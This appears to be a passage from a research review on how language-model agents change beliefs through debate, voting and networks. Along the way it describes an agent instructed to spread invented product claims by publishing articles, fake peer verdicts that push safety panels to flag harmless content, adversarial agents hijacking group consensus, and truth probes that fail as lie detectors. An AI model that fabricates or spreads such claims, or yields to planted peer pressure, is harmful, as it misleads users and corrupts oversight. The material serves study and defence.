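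Other experiments found that a role changes the internal state much less. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures such as Darwin and used a probe to measure how true the models represented false claims of the period to be, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether". Prompts and examples changed the models' answers but had little effect on the probe's truth scores. Even after training on a character's answers, Llama 3.3 70B represented these claims as only slightly more true than before (a shift of 0.05, where 0 is a typical false statement and 1 a typical true one). When challenged, it defended only 14% of them.

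The two results may differ because the model in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations had already asserted the disputed claims repeatedly. A prompt that introduces Darwin describes a character but does not have the model repeatedly argue for the aether.

### What this means for lie detectors

Some researchers hope to use truth probes as lie detectors that flag when a model says something its internal state marks as false. If that marking changes with the model's role, a detector could miss false claims just when two agents have persuaded each other of them. It could also flag a true statement as a lie.

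von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes on models playing flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters with false beliefs. They defined a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. This counts a flat-earther's sincere claim as a lie, but it suits a detector meant to protect users, who receive the same false information either way.

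Many of the probes failed, especially when the true and false answers both appeared under the same character's prompt. Some tracked whether the model had followed instructions. In one test, the prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer was in round brackets and the false one in square brackets, so a probe that tracked obedience instead of truth would pick the false one. Every existing probe failed at least one of three such tests.

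A new probe, trained partly on answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three and best separated the characters' true statements from their false ones overall. A role therefore does not necessarily erase the information the ordinary assistant would use. Lampinen and colleagues' probe may have mixed truth with something else that depends on the role, since opposite day was the only such case in its training data. Even a perfect probe of this kind would show how the model answers as an ordinary assistant, which is not necessarily how it should answer after a partner has given it good new evidence.

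### Stated answers and actions

Actions provide another check. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions before and after they debated another model for up to ten rounds. One dilemma was whether a hospital should move a ventilator from one patient to another. The researchers recorded the model's stated position and, separately, what it did or said it would do, such as using a software tool to reassign the ventilator. The shares that changed were:

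| Model | Stated position | Action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% |

If the two columns cover the same cases, GPT-5 changed its position without changing its action in at least 14% of them, which is consistent with compliance. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its action without changing its position in at least 15%, which compliance does not explain. When only one model was trying to persuade the other, stated positions mostly changed in the early rounds, while actions changed more as the conversation continued. An experimenter who stopped after two rounds might therefore conclude that only the stated position had changed.

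Geng and colleagues caution that a model's internal beliefs may not match its stated positions or its actions. The debate instructions also told each model to take a side, which could have influenced both measures if the model stayed in that role. Some of the changes may be the kind of instability that Hao and colleagues found, since the rates count every change from the first answer.

### A test that could separate the readings

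No single measure separates persuasion, compliance and role-play. Batra and colleagues found that many switches can be read before the model reasons, but this doesn't distinguish the three, because any of them could happen that early. To tell them apart, an experiment would have to vary the audience, the role and the evidence independently.

Suppose B switches from "bedroom" to "kitchen" after A's report. The experimenter makes three copies of B's context and gives each one chance to search a room, with a reward for finding the apple. The first copy expects A to see its choice, the second does not, and the third reads the same reports as a neutral judge of a conversation between two other robots. If B was complying, it should return to the bedroom once A can't see it. If B was playing a role, it should choose the kitchen in private but may return to the bedroom as a judge. If A persuaded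 B, all three copies should choose the kitchen.

The experimenter would then change A's stated reliability from 80% to 50%. If B was persuaded, it should go back to choosing the bedroom, because A's reports are now right only half the time. A model that is complying or playing along has less reason to respond to that number. Changing the number also guards against a flaw in the judge condition, since a judge might choose the bedroom simply because judges are skeptical. Including cases where A is right would show whether the judge was weighing the evidence or rejecting every claim.

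The test needs a reflection control to exclude switches that would have happened anyway. It also needs several wordings of the private question, because any single wording may prompt B to play a particular role. With an open model, researchers could also use Ni and Zou's method, giving B a task with an unspoken middle step and changing that step inside the model. If this changed B's private choice but not what B told A, the old premise would be affecting B's actions while B publicly agreed with A.

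## How much is agreement between agents worth as evidence?

Suppose robot A considers the apple equally likely to be in the kitchen or the bedroom. The robots' owner, who is right 80% of the time, says it is in the kitchen, and by Bayes' rule A's odds become 4:1 for the kitchen. A passes the claim on to robot B, which has no information of its own, and B replies that the apple is in the kitchen. If A counts this reply as a fresh report from a source that is right 80% of the time, it multiplies its odds by 4 again and reaches 16:1. Repeating the exchange once more brings the odds to 64:1. A is now over 98% sure, although its only evidence is the owner's remark, which justifies 80% confidence.

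B's agreement is evidence for A's claim only if B would have been less likely to agree had the apple been in the bedroom. An agent that repeats whatever it hears would agree either way, so A's odds should stay at 4:1, whether A persuaded B or B was only complying. If B might have recognized a false claim, its agreement is worth a little. Suppose B never objects to a true claim and objects to a false one 10% of the time. Its agreement then multiplies A's odds by 1/0.9, from 4:1 to about 4.4:1.

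### Counting independent voters

Agents can also share mistakes without having spoken. To measure this, score each agent 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let r be the correlation between two agents' scores across many questions. If each score has variance v, the average score of N agents has variance

[N v + N(N − 1) r v] / N² = v [1 + (N − 1) r] / N.

The average of n independent agents would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective independent voters:

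n = N / (1 + (N − 1) r).

A group of k agents whose scores have correlation r is equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent agents. For two agents with r = 0.8, this is 2/1.8, or about 1.1. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here. The formula assumes that every pair is equally correlated. It also matches only the spread of the group's scores, so it is a rough guide to how often a vote will be right.

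Copies of one model have the same weights, so their errors are correlated from the start. If training left a false fact in those weights, every copy has it. Their answers differ only because of random sampling and differences in their contexts. Voting among copies therefore reduces occasional errors but makes the model's usual mistakes more frequent. For two-way questions, a vote of three copies raises accuracy from 70% to 78% on a question the model usually gets right, but lowers it from 30% to 22% on one it usually gets wrong.

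Agreement between different models is weaker evidence than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which would make even unrelated models agree more often than chance. But models from the same developer made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

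*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. Their vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent models with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Many of these sentences were ambiguous enough to divide the human judges, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

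A panel can be useful even if it has few effective voters. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked labels for online shopping. The panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent voters, yet it outperformed every one of its members. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt.

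### When ideal agents must agree

Two classic results in economics concern agreement between ideal reasoners. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) considers two people with a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Each then learns something privately. Aumann proves that if their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end, which is the same structure as common ground.

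To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that A's probability is 60%. Then A's probability is 60% in every situation compatible with what is commonly known, so its average over those situations is also 60%. The same reasoning applies to B's probability. Since both averages cover the same situations and use the same prior, they must be equal.

Two agents can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In Aumann's example, an apple is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, and two robots each estimate the probability that it is in either box 1 or box 4. It is actually in box 1. Robot A can tell only whether the apple is in the first two boxes or the last two, and robot B can tell only whether it is in box 4. Each knows what the other can detect. A can narrow it down to boxes 1 and 2, so it gives a probability of 1/2, while B can narrow it down to boxes 1, 2 and 3, so it gives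 1/3.

Each robot can work out the other's number without asking. A knows that the apple isn't in box 4, so B's number must be 1/3, and B knows that A's number is 1/2 whichever half A has detected. They can still disagree because B can't rule out box 3, and if the apple were there, A would not know whether B's number was 1/3 or 1.

A and B reach agreement by saying their numbers aloud. When B announces 1/3, it becomes common knowledge that box 4 is empty. If the apple were in box 3, A would now know that the answer was no and would say 0. Instead, A says 1/2 again, so B rules out box 3 and moves to 1/2. Unlike B's echo of the owner's remark, A's repetition is evidence, because A would have said 0 if the apple had been in box 3.

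Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, prove that if the number of possibilities is finite, two such agents always reach agreement in a finite number of steps by taking turns stating and revising their probabilities. The agents may repeat the same conflicting opinions for any number of rounds before suddenly agreeing.

The opinion they agree on can still differ from the one their combined evidence supports. In an example from an online review of *We Can't Disagree Forever*, two people each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that their numbers match. Each says 1/6 whatever they rolled, so they agree from the start and would learn nothing however many times they exchanged estimates. If both rolled a six and one reveals their roll, the other knows that the numbers match.

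Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also show that such cases are rare. If the dice are very slightly uneven, each number leads to a slightly different probability, so stating the probability reveals the number. This works only if the speaker states the probability exactly and the listener works out what evidence would produce it. Language models that say "about 17%", or only "probably not", lose that information, so such cases are likely to matter more for them than for ideal agents.

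Another example from the review is closer to the echo. A coin lands on one side 90% of the time, and two people want to know whether that side is heads. Each sees one of two flips without knowing which the other saw, and both see heads. Each is 90% sure before they talk. After exchanging opinions, they agree on 94%. If they also said which flip they saw, they would agree on 90% for the same flip and 99% for different flips. So how much their agreement is worth depends on whether they have the same evidence, which they cannot tell from their opinions alone.

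These results concern whether the agents' beliefs are consistent, not whether they are true. Two copies of a model may have roughly the same prior, but if that prior contains a false belief, ideal reasoning could lead both to the same wrong answer. It is also hard to tell from a transcript whether the agents combined their evidence well. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) prove in *Rational Dialogues* that any finite exchange of probabilities could come from two ideal reasoners, provided that neither claims certainty without the other agreeing at once. For example, two ideal reasoners could both say 25% twice and then both jump to 75%.

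### Why debate alone may not help

Developers often have several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) argues that most of the benefit comes from the vote. In its model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer and chooses each answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

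Let a be the weight of the correct answer and b the total weight of the others, so that an agent's belief in the correct answer is p = a/(a + b). If N identical agents all hear one another, an average of Np of them will give the correct answer, and the expected new belief is

(a + Np) / (a + b + N) = p,

because a = p(a + b). A lucky round raises the belief and an unlucky one lowers it, but on average it stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

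Suppose five agents start with weights of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for the only wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. If all five give the correct answer in the first round, their belief in it rises to 80%, and if none does, it falls to 30%. Averaged over all possible first rounds, their belief is still 60%. A vote before any discussion would be right 68% of the time, because the agents' random errors partly cancel. A vote after one round of discussion would be right 67% of the time, because the agents have all moved in the same direction.

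The result assumes that each agent counts its peers' answers without weighing their reasons, so a correct answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. It also assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it hears, itself included. This is true of identical agents that all hear one another, but it can fail if three agents are connected in a line, so that the outer two hear only the middle one. Choi and colleagues also show that when the agents differ, a measure of the whole group's belief stays the same on average.

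The first assumption is the most doubtful. A good argument can expose an error that the listener can check, and in experiments by Batra and colleagues, a peer's reasoning moved two models more than its answer alone did. That alone doesn't show that debate favors the truth, because wrong answers come with reasoning too. If models could recognize the better argument, belief in the correct answer would tend to rise.

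In experiments with small models, debate was no more accurate than a vote. Choi and colleagues gave five copies of a model seven sets of questions and tried three ways of connecting the agents, each for two, three or five rounds. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent's first answer was right 72% of the time on average, a vote 77%, and the best form of debate 74%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62%, 72% and 70%. The average accuracy of individual agents barely changed from round to round, as the theory predicts.

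One exception was on medical questions, where debate reached 84% accuracy and a vote 82% when the agents were given roles such as doctor and psychologist. In a similar test on mathematics problems, the vote remained ahead. In another version of debate, any agent that gave a correct answer kept it. This raised accuracy on logic questions after five rounds from 50% to 68%, so debate has room to help, but the method requires someone to know the answers already.

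### More agreement, including on errors

The 2026 debates by Batra and colleagues measured what discussion did to the group's independence as well as its accuracy. Each group consisted of three copies of one model, and agents in the reflection control saw no peer messages. The results for questions with a reference answer were:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after debate, compared with a vote on first answers | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
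| Unanimous wrong answers after debate, compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Effective voters after three rounds of debate | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Effective voters after three rounds of reflection | 1.31 | 1.62 | 1.27 |
| Effective voters after twelve rounds of debate, disputed questions | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Effective voters after twelve rounds of reflection, disputed questions | 2.10 | 1.70 | 1.77 |

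The accuracy comparison leaves out questions where the software could not read an agent's answer. Unreadable answers were most common in the first round, so including them would have raised debate's apparent gain to about 3 points. The gain for Llama is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Even without any messages, three copies amounted to only 1.3 to 1.6 voters across all the questions. Debate reduced this to 1.07, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9. The last two rows cover only questions on which the three first answers differed. This excludes questions that all three agents found easy, so the number of voters is higher than it would be across all questions. The fair comparison is between debate and reflection on the same questions.

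Debate also made unanimity a poor sign of accuracy. After debate, the Qwen group was wrong on 10.8% of questions and unanimously wrong on 9.8%, so the agents all agreed on the wrong answer in about nine in ten of the group's errors. For Llama, the share was about 87%. A developer who had a person check only the disputed answers would miss most of the errors.

When a debate began with a two-to-one split and ended in unanimity, the group settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. For Qwen and Gemma, this share was about the same whether the final answer was right or wrong. When the first vote was wrong, the Qwen and Llama groups both unanimously agreed on that wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% and 43%, respectively, when they only reflected. We would expect this if the agents mostly adopted whichever answer had the most votes.

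With Qwen, debate beat the vote by 15 points on academic problems but matched or trailed it on other kinds of question. This may be because agents can often check a step in an academic argument. The evidence for this explanation is limited, because the result comes from one model and the broader group of knowledge questions that includes these problems improved by only 1.1 points.

### A shared message before the vote

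Agents can also lose the benefit of voting without talking to each other, if they all read the same misleading message. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, August 2026) tested panels that decide whether content is unsafe. Six open models judged each item alone, then judged it again after reading a message in which six invented peers either gave the wrong verdict or abstained. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models voted "unsafe".

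One harmless item asked for the best way to gut a fish. All six models called it safe when they judged it alone, and all six called it unsafe after the invented peers did. Across six datasets, the rates of false alarms on harmless content were:

| | Average model | Panel vote | Panel vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| After six peers abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
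| After six peers said "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

When the models judged alone, the panel raised more false alarms than independent errors would have produced, so the models shared some of their mistakes. After the misleading message, independence no longer mattered, because a vote helps only when most of the voters are more likely to be right than wrong. Six independent judges that are each wrong 87.5% of the time would reach a wrong majority 97% of the time, and the models' unequal error rates raise that to 100%.

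The number of effective voters would not reveal this problem, because it measures how correlated the models' errors are, not how common they are. Over a longer period, though, a shared message that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong would also produce correlation, because the models would tend to be right or wrong together.

Hu and Qu compared peers that sent the misleading message with peers that abstained, so the results do not separate the effect of social pressure from that of reading the word "unsafe" as an answer. In the three datasets that tested both directions, when a peer verdict contradicted their own, the models adopted it 75% of the time if it was "unsafe" but only 17% of the time if it was "safe". The panel therefore missed only slightly more harmful content than before (7.7%, up from 6.3%). In a smaller test of newer models, GPT-5.4-mini changed between 12% and 58% of its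 correct "safe" verdicts, depending on the dataset.

### What a vote cannot combine

In all these comparisons, every agent saw the same question, so there was little private evidence for discussion to bring out. Voting is much less useful when each agent has a different piece of the evidence.

Suppose both robots start with odds of 3:1 that the apple is in the bedroom. Each then finds a separate clue that is twice as likely if the apple is in the kitchen. Each robot's odds fall to 3:2, so both still vote for the bedroom. But the two clues together reduce the odds to 3:4, which favors the kitchen. The robots agree, without having influenced each other, on the answer that their combined evidence makes less likely, and no way of counting their two votes would select the kitchen.

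If the two agents describe their clues to each other, both will switch to the kitchen. If they state only their probabilities, an ideal listener could still infer the strength of its partner's clue, because a fall from 75% to 60% for the bedroom means the clue favored the kitchen by a factor of 2. A listener that instead treated its partner's 60% as independent support for the bedroom would multiply its own odds of 3:2 by its partner's 3:2 and become 69% sure of the bedroom, when the combined evidence supports only 43%.

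The puzzles that Sun and colleagues divided between two agents are an extreme case, because neither agent could solve them alone. Voting on the agents' separate answers would have been little better than guessing, but the pairs solved many of the puzzles by talking. Such agents should share facts as well as conclusions, since even exactly correct probabilities left out information needed for the answer in Chu and Shen's order-checking task.

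## How do false beliefs spread and persist among many agents?

Suppose the owner buys thirty robots, and robot A tells its neighbors that the apple is on the kitchen table when it isn't. Any robot that accepts the claim may repeat it. Belief contagion is the spread of a belief, true or false, from agent to agent through messages. How far a belief spreads depends largely on how many neighbors have to assert it before the next robot accepts it.

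In simple contagion, one contact can be enough to convince a robot. If each contact independently has a 20% chance of convincing it, k contacts convince it with probability 1 − 0.8^k, which is 20% for one contact, 36% for two and 49% for three. In complex contagion, a robot needs to hear the claim from several neighbors. The probability that it is convinced is near zero with one neighbor and rises steeply around some larger number, so its graph is S-shaped.

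The two kinds of contagion spread best on different networks. Suppose the robots form a large ring in which each one talks to the two nearest robots on either side and accepts a claim once two neighbors have asserted it. If robots 1 and 2 believe the claim, robot 3 hears it from both and accepts it. Robot 4 then hears it from 2 and 3, and so on around the ring. If the same number of links connected random pairs of robots, robots 1 and 2 would probably have no neighbor in common, and the claim would stop there. A simple contagion would usually travel faster over the random links, because they reach distant robots instead of ones that have already heard the claim.

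### How many endorsements does a claim need?

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured this curve for two small open models. They gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct a claim such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston". The prompt said that k of its 10 peers had accepted the claim and that the rest had not weighed in, and it asked for one word, ADOPT or DECLINE. The model could not look up the answer, and the researchers could make the claim less plausible by changing the temperature. They calculated the probability of adoption from the scores a and d that the model gave to the two words:

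p(k) = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)).

They then raised k from 0 to 10 and recorded the threshold, the number of endorsements at which p reached 50%.

The curve was S-shaped. A plausible temperature needed the endorsement of 3 peers if they were experts and 9.4 (read off the curve) if they were unreliable. Implausible temperatures needed more endorsements, and so did 22°C when the prompt had mentioned a heat wave or a cold snap. Mistral-7B also gave an S-shaped curve, with thresholds of 2.1 for plausible temperatures, 5.2 for borderline ones and 9.9 for implausible ones, but it rejected nearly everything from unreliable peers.

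Bayes' rule also produces an S-shape, so the shape alone does not show that a model is giving in to pressure. Suppose a robot thinks a claim is 5% likely, so its odds are 1:19, and each independent endorsement doubles them. One endorsement raises the probability to about 10%, four raise it to 46%, and eight to 93%. If Qwen's answers are treated as Bayesian updates, an expert's endorsement moved its log-odds about three times as far as an unreliable peer's. But endorsements in a spreading rumor are not independent, since each neighbor may have accepted the claim because the others had.

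The prompt may also have helped produce the curve. It described the model as a reasonable person who tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, which nearly describes complex contagion. When the prompt described a credulous character instead, one peer was enough, and a hardened character never accepted the claim. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how far instructions can set an agent's threshold than of where the threshold lies without them.

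### From one agent to thirty

Banerjee and Moghaddas then placed 30 such agents in a network, with some believing the claim from the start. At each step, the software told every undecided agent what share of its neighbors believed the claim, as a number out of ten, and the model's probability of adoption determined whether the agent adopted it too. Plausible claims spread to nearly everyone and implausible ones stalled. For claims in between, the same starting conditions sometimes led to wide adoption and sometimes to very little.

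In that middle range, an average of 67% of agents ended up accepting the claim when the network was clustered, compared with 43% when the links were mostly random. In a clustered network, an agent's neighbors tend to be neighbors of each other. Agents had the same average number of neighbors in both networks. The figures were 83% and 65% with Mistral, and 62% and 48% with claims about commuting times. Clusters favor a belief only if agents seldom accept it without reinforcement but usually do with it, and the researchers chose claims that met this condition.

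They also tested whether a consensus would outlast the pressure that created it, this time letting ordinary agents drop the belief as well as adopt it. They added permanent believers to the network a few at a time until the claim took hold, then removed them. It took considerable pressure to establish an implausible claim, but once all the agents believed it, they kept believing it even after the last permanent believer was gone.

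This result is unsurprising given the set-up. By the time the permanent believers left, each remaining agent was reading that all ten of its peers held the belief. No agent argued against it, and none ever learned what the next day's weather was. The result shows that agents can sustain a belief by endorsing it to one another when they encounter no counterarguments or outside evidence. It does not show what would happen if one agent could observe the weather.

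These agents also saw only a count of endorsers and did not talk with their peers. They read no reasons, and peers who had not accepted the claim were silent rather than opposed. Live messages that give reasons could make a belief spread more easily or help agents resist it.

### How an invented claim acquires evidence

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how false beliefs spread among agents that can publish content as well as endorse claims. They drew an analogy with the Mandela effect, a false memory that many people share. The researchers wrote 540 false claims about things that do not exist, such as a seventh member of a real pop group, and had six agents discuss each one. One agent, the fabricator, was instructed to promote the claim. The other five, which they call honest, had no such instructions.

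The agents shared a simulated web that at first held only genuine background pages. The fabricator began by sending messages and publishing an article. Then, in each of ten rounds, every agent:

- searched the web for the claim and read excerpts from the top three results;
- accepted the claim, rejected it or said it was uncertain, and sent its neighbors a message of up to 30 words;
- rewrote a private note that only it would read in the next round;
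- published an article of 200 to 300 words supporting the claim, if it had accepted it.

One claim concerned the "Xiaomi Smart Band Rowan", a fitness band that Xiaomi never made. In the first round, an honest agent running on GPT-5.5 found the fabricator's article and two pages about real Xiaomi bands. It replied that it was uncertain because only one source mentioned the Rowan and there was not enough independent evidence. In the second round, a neighbor told it that the claim was true, and all three search results described the Rowan. These articles were not independent, since the fabricator had written one and two honest agents that had accepted the claim had written the others. The agent accepted the claim and published its own article.

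The models rarely accepted such claims when asked about them directly, but often did after ten rounds. These are the acceptance rates among honest agents when all six agents could message each other:

| Honest agents' model | Asked alone | Fabricator runs on the same model | Fabricator runs on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 87.7% | 73.2% |
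| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 52.3% | 30.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 47.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 34.0% | 17.6% |

The last column comes from a sample of 100 claims, so small differences between the columns mean little. Still, Claude Opus 5 was much harder to fool when a weak model wrote the fabrications. Stronger models may write more convincing articles, or agents may find text from their own model more convincing. The Llama-3.1-8B results point towards the first explanation, since its agents accepted 81% of claims from a Qwen3-8B fabricator and 65% from a Llama fabricator.

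Yu and colleagues next switched off parts of the system, using Qwen3-8B, which accepted 84.4% of the claims with everything on. It accepted 85.0% with web search alone and 27.5% with conversation alone. With memory alone it accepted 6.6%, close to the 4.1% for a direct question, as expected when neither search nor conversation could introduce the claim. Acceptance was still 83.1% when honest agents published nothing, so although the loop in the Rowan example is real, the fabricator's own articles accounted for most of the acceptance.

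This looks more like simple than complex contagion. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B accepted 88% of claims when one of ten search results was a fabricated article, so repetition could add little. Unlike in Banerjee and Moghaddas's networks, the pattern of links between agents hardly affected how many believed a claim in the end, because an agent with no link to the fabricator could still find its articles on the shared web. The comparison with conversation is somewhat unequal, however, because an article could be ten times as long as a message.

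Some of this trust was reasonable. A person who reads an article about a new fitness band will usually believe that the band exists, and nothing on the simulated web contradicted this. Accepting impossible claims is harder to defend, but the four Qwen models accepted 82% of the claims that broke a law of physics, a definition or a fixed rule, compared with 98% of the most plausible claims. All 540 claims were false, so the experiment cannot show how much more readily the models would have accepted true ones.

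The false beliefs also affected what agents later recommended. For 260 of the claims, the researchers asked each honest agent to name three items of the relevant kind, such as three fitness bands. GPT-5.5 included the invented item in 35.5% of its answers and Claude Opus 5 in 15.3%. When the agents could search again before answering, the rates fell only slightly, to 30.1% and 13.1%.

### After the fabricator leaves

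Yu and colleagues removed the fabricator halfway through some of the runs but left its articles on the web. In those runs, the share of honest agents that accepted the claims changed by less than one percentage point between rounds 5 and 10, at every level of plausibility and for both models tested. A fabricator that stayed active gained at most 2.6 points more. The articles still appeared in search results, so the agents had about the same reasons to believe the claims as before. The experiment ended after round 10, so nobody knows how much longer the beliefs would have lasted.

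Corrections made agents less likely to accept false claims. After round 5, the researchers either added one article refuting the claim to the web or sent every honest agent a notice from the platform saying that the claim was false. By round 10, Qwen3-8B agents accepted 84.4% of the claims with no correction, 57.1% after a refutation, and 27.8% after a notice. The share of claims that all five honest agents accepted fell from 81.5% to 10.9% after the notice.

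A consensus among agents is therefore easier to reverse than Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiment suggests, provided that a correction reaches every agent. The agents may have followed the notice because of its official label rather than because they weighed the evidence. The researchers did not test a notice that wrongly called a true claim false, and an attacker could exploit a model that obeys any such notice. The next section covers which protections work without making agents reject true claims.

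### Stubborn agents and specialists

A fabricator never changes its mind, and that alone can give it a large influence. A model from sociology, named after Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, describes how:

new opinion = s × starting opinion + (1 − s) × average of the opinions heard.

Here s is the agent's stubbornness, and the average can include the agent's own current opinion. For example, an opinion of 1 could mean "the apple is certainly in the kitchen" and 0 could mean "it certainly isn't". Robot A stays at 1 whatever it hears. Robot B starts at 0 and gives equal weight to A's opinion and its own. If B has no stubbornness, its opinion moves to 0.5, then 0.75, and approaches 1. If its stubbornness is 0.2, its opinion settles at 0.67.

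*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) reports that this model describes groups of language model agents surprisingly accurately, across several model families, and uses it to determine when a single adversarial agent can take over a group's consensus. According to idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), a press release about the research, such an agent only has to keep arguing for its position through the ordinary channels, without access to the others' instructions. Its success also depends on how well connected it is and how readily the others change their minds.

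Real groups of agents may also combine models with different training. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, July 2026) tested networks of 48 agents on 20 statements about medicines, such as the true statement that terbutaline treats asthma. Some networks used only Llama-3.1-8B, a general model. Others mixed it with 14 specialist versions of Llama 3, with extra training in fields such as medicine, chemistry and computer security. In each of ten rounds, an agent read how many of its neighbors thought the statement correct, incorrect or neither, along with their roles, and then answered again.

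Copies of the general model changed their beliefs more often when given different roles, such as "mathematician", but they often changed back. The share of agents that held the most common view rose by only 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 17 to 19 points in networks with specialists, where it started at about 70%. Part of this difference arises because all agents already agreed at the start of 65% of the runs with role labels, so the share could not rise in those runs.

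Matching the labels to the specialists' actual training made no detectable difference to consensus. A network whose medical model was labeled "clinical physician" moved about as far towards agreement as one with randomly assigned labels. Savcisens and colleagues conclude that what the models know matters more than what the prompt calls them. They measured agreement rather than accuracy, so a rise could reflect the spread of either a true or a false belief. As in Banerjee and Moghaddas's study, the agents saw only a summary of their neighbors' opinions, and the researchers kept no history of the exchange from round to round.

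### What Moltbook can show

The largest public record of agents talking to one another comes from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote, much as people do on Reddit. Within days, some appeared to have founded a religion based on crustaceans, called for the end of humanity and invented a secret language. These would be striking examples of belief contagion if the ideas had passed from agent to agent.

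Many of the themes that spread among agents on Moltbook probably came from people. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how much people were steering the agents. The software behind most of the agents prompts them at regular intervals, typically every few hours, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any time. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average, so a low ratio means regular posting and suggests autonomy. By this measure, 15.3% of the accounts looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six widely reported themes to the accounts that first posted them, and none of those accounts was clearly autonomous.

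The timing of posts is an imperfect sign of human control. An agent can post irregularly because its computer was off or because it found nothing to reply to, and a person can schedule promotional posts at regular intervals. Li checks the method against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents back in. Irregular accounts dominated the first six hours after the restart, as expected if irregular posting indicates human control. But Li also attributes a high share of regular accounts over the next few days to agents that needed no manual set-up, which is hard to reconcile with owners having to log their agents back in.

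Other features of the site make it still harder to tell who believed what. Four accounts, probably under one person's control, wrote about a third of all comments. Security researchers found that anyone could post under any agent's name. The site's own instructions suggested topics to the agents, so thousands of similar posts could have come from those instructions even if no agent influenced another.

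Studies of the agents' conversations found little sign that they influenced each other. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, compared agents' posts over time and found that agents hardly adapted to the ones they interacted with, a pattern they call "interaction without influence". The site's average topic soon stabilized, but individual agents did not become more alike. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, classed 88.8% of comments as shallow and found that only 4.1% of interactions were reciprocated. Shallow, mostly unreciprocated exchanges provide little of the repeated contact that a complex contagion needs to spread.

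These results do not rule out belief contagion. An agent can accept a false claim from a post without changing what it usually writes about, and comparing topics would miss that. Zhang and colleagues also found that adversarial posts, such as attempts to manipulate other agents, drew six times as much engagement as normal ones. Engagement shows that agents saw these posts, but not that they accepted the claims, since a reply can be a refusal. To measure whether agents adopt claims they read on Moltbook, researchers would need to know what each agent believed before it read a post and what it did afterwards, and the public record doesn't include this information.

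The posts could also influence models that never visit the site, if developers include the posts in training data. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on Moltbook text, and its truthfulness score fell from 0.366 to 0.187. A large amount of careless writing might have the same effect, even if it contained no belief that had spread among agents. The researchers lean towards calling the site a "harmless slopocalypse".

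### Shared errors, planted falsehoods and changing goals

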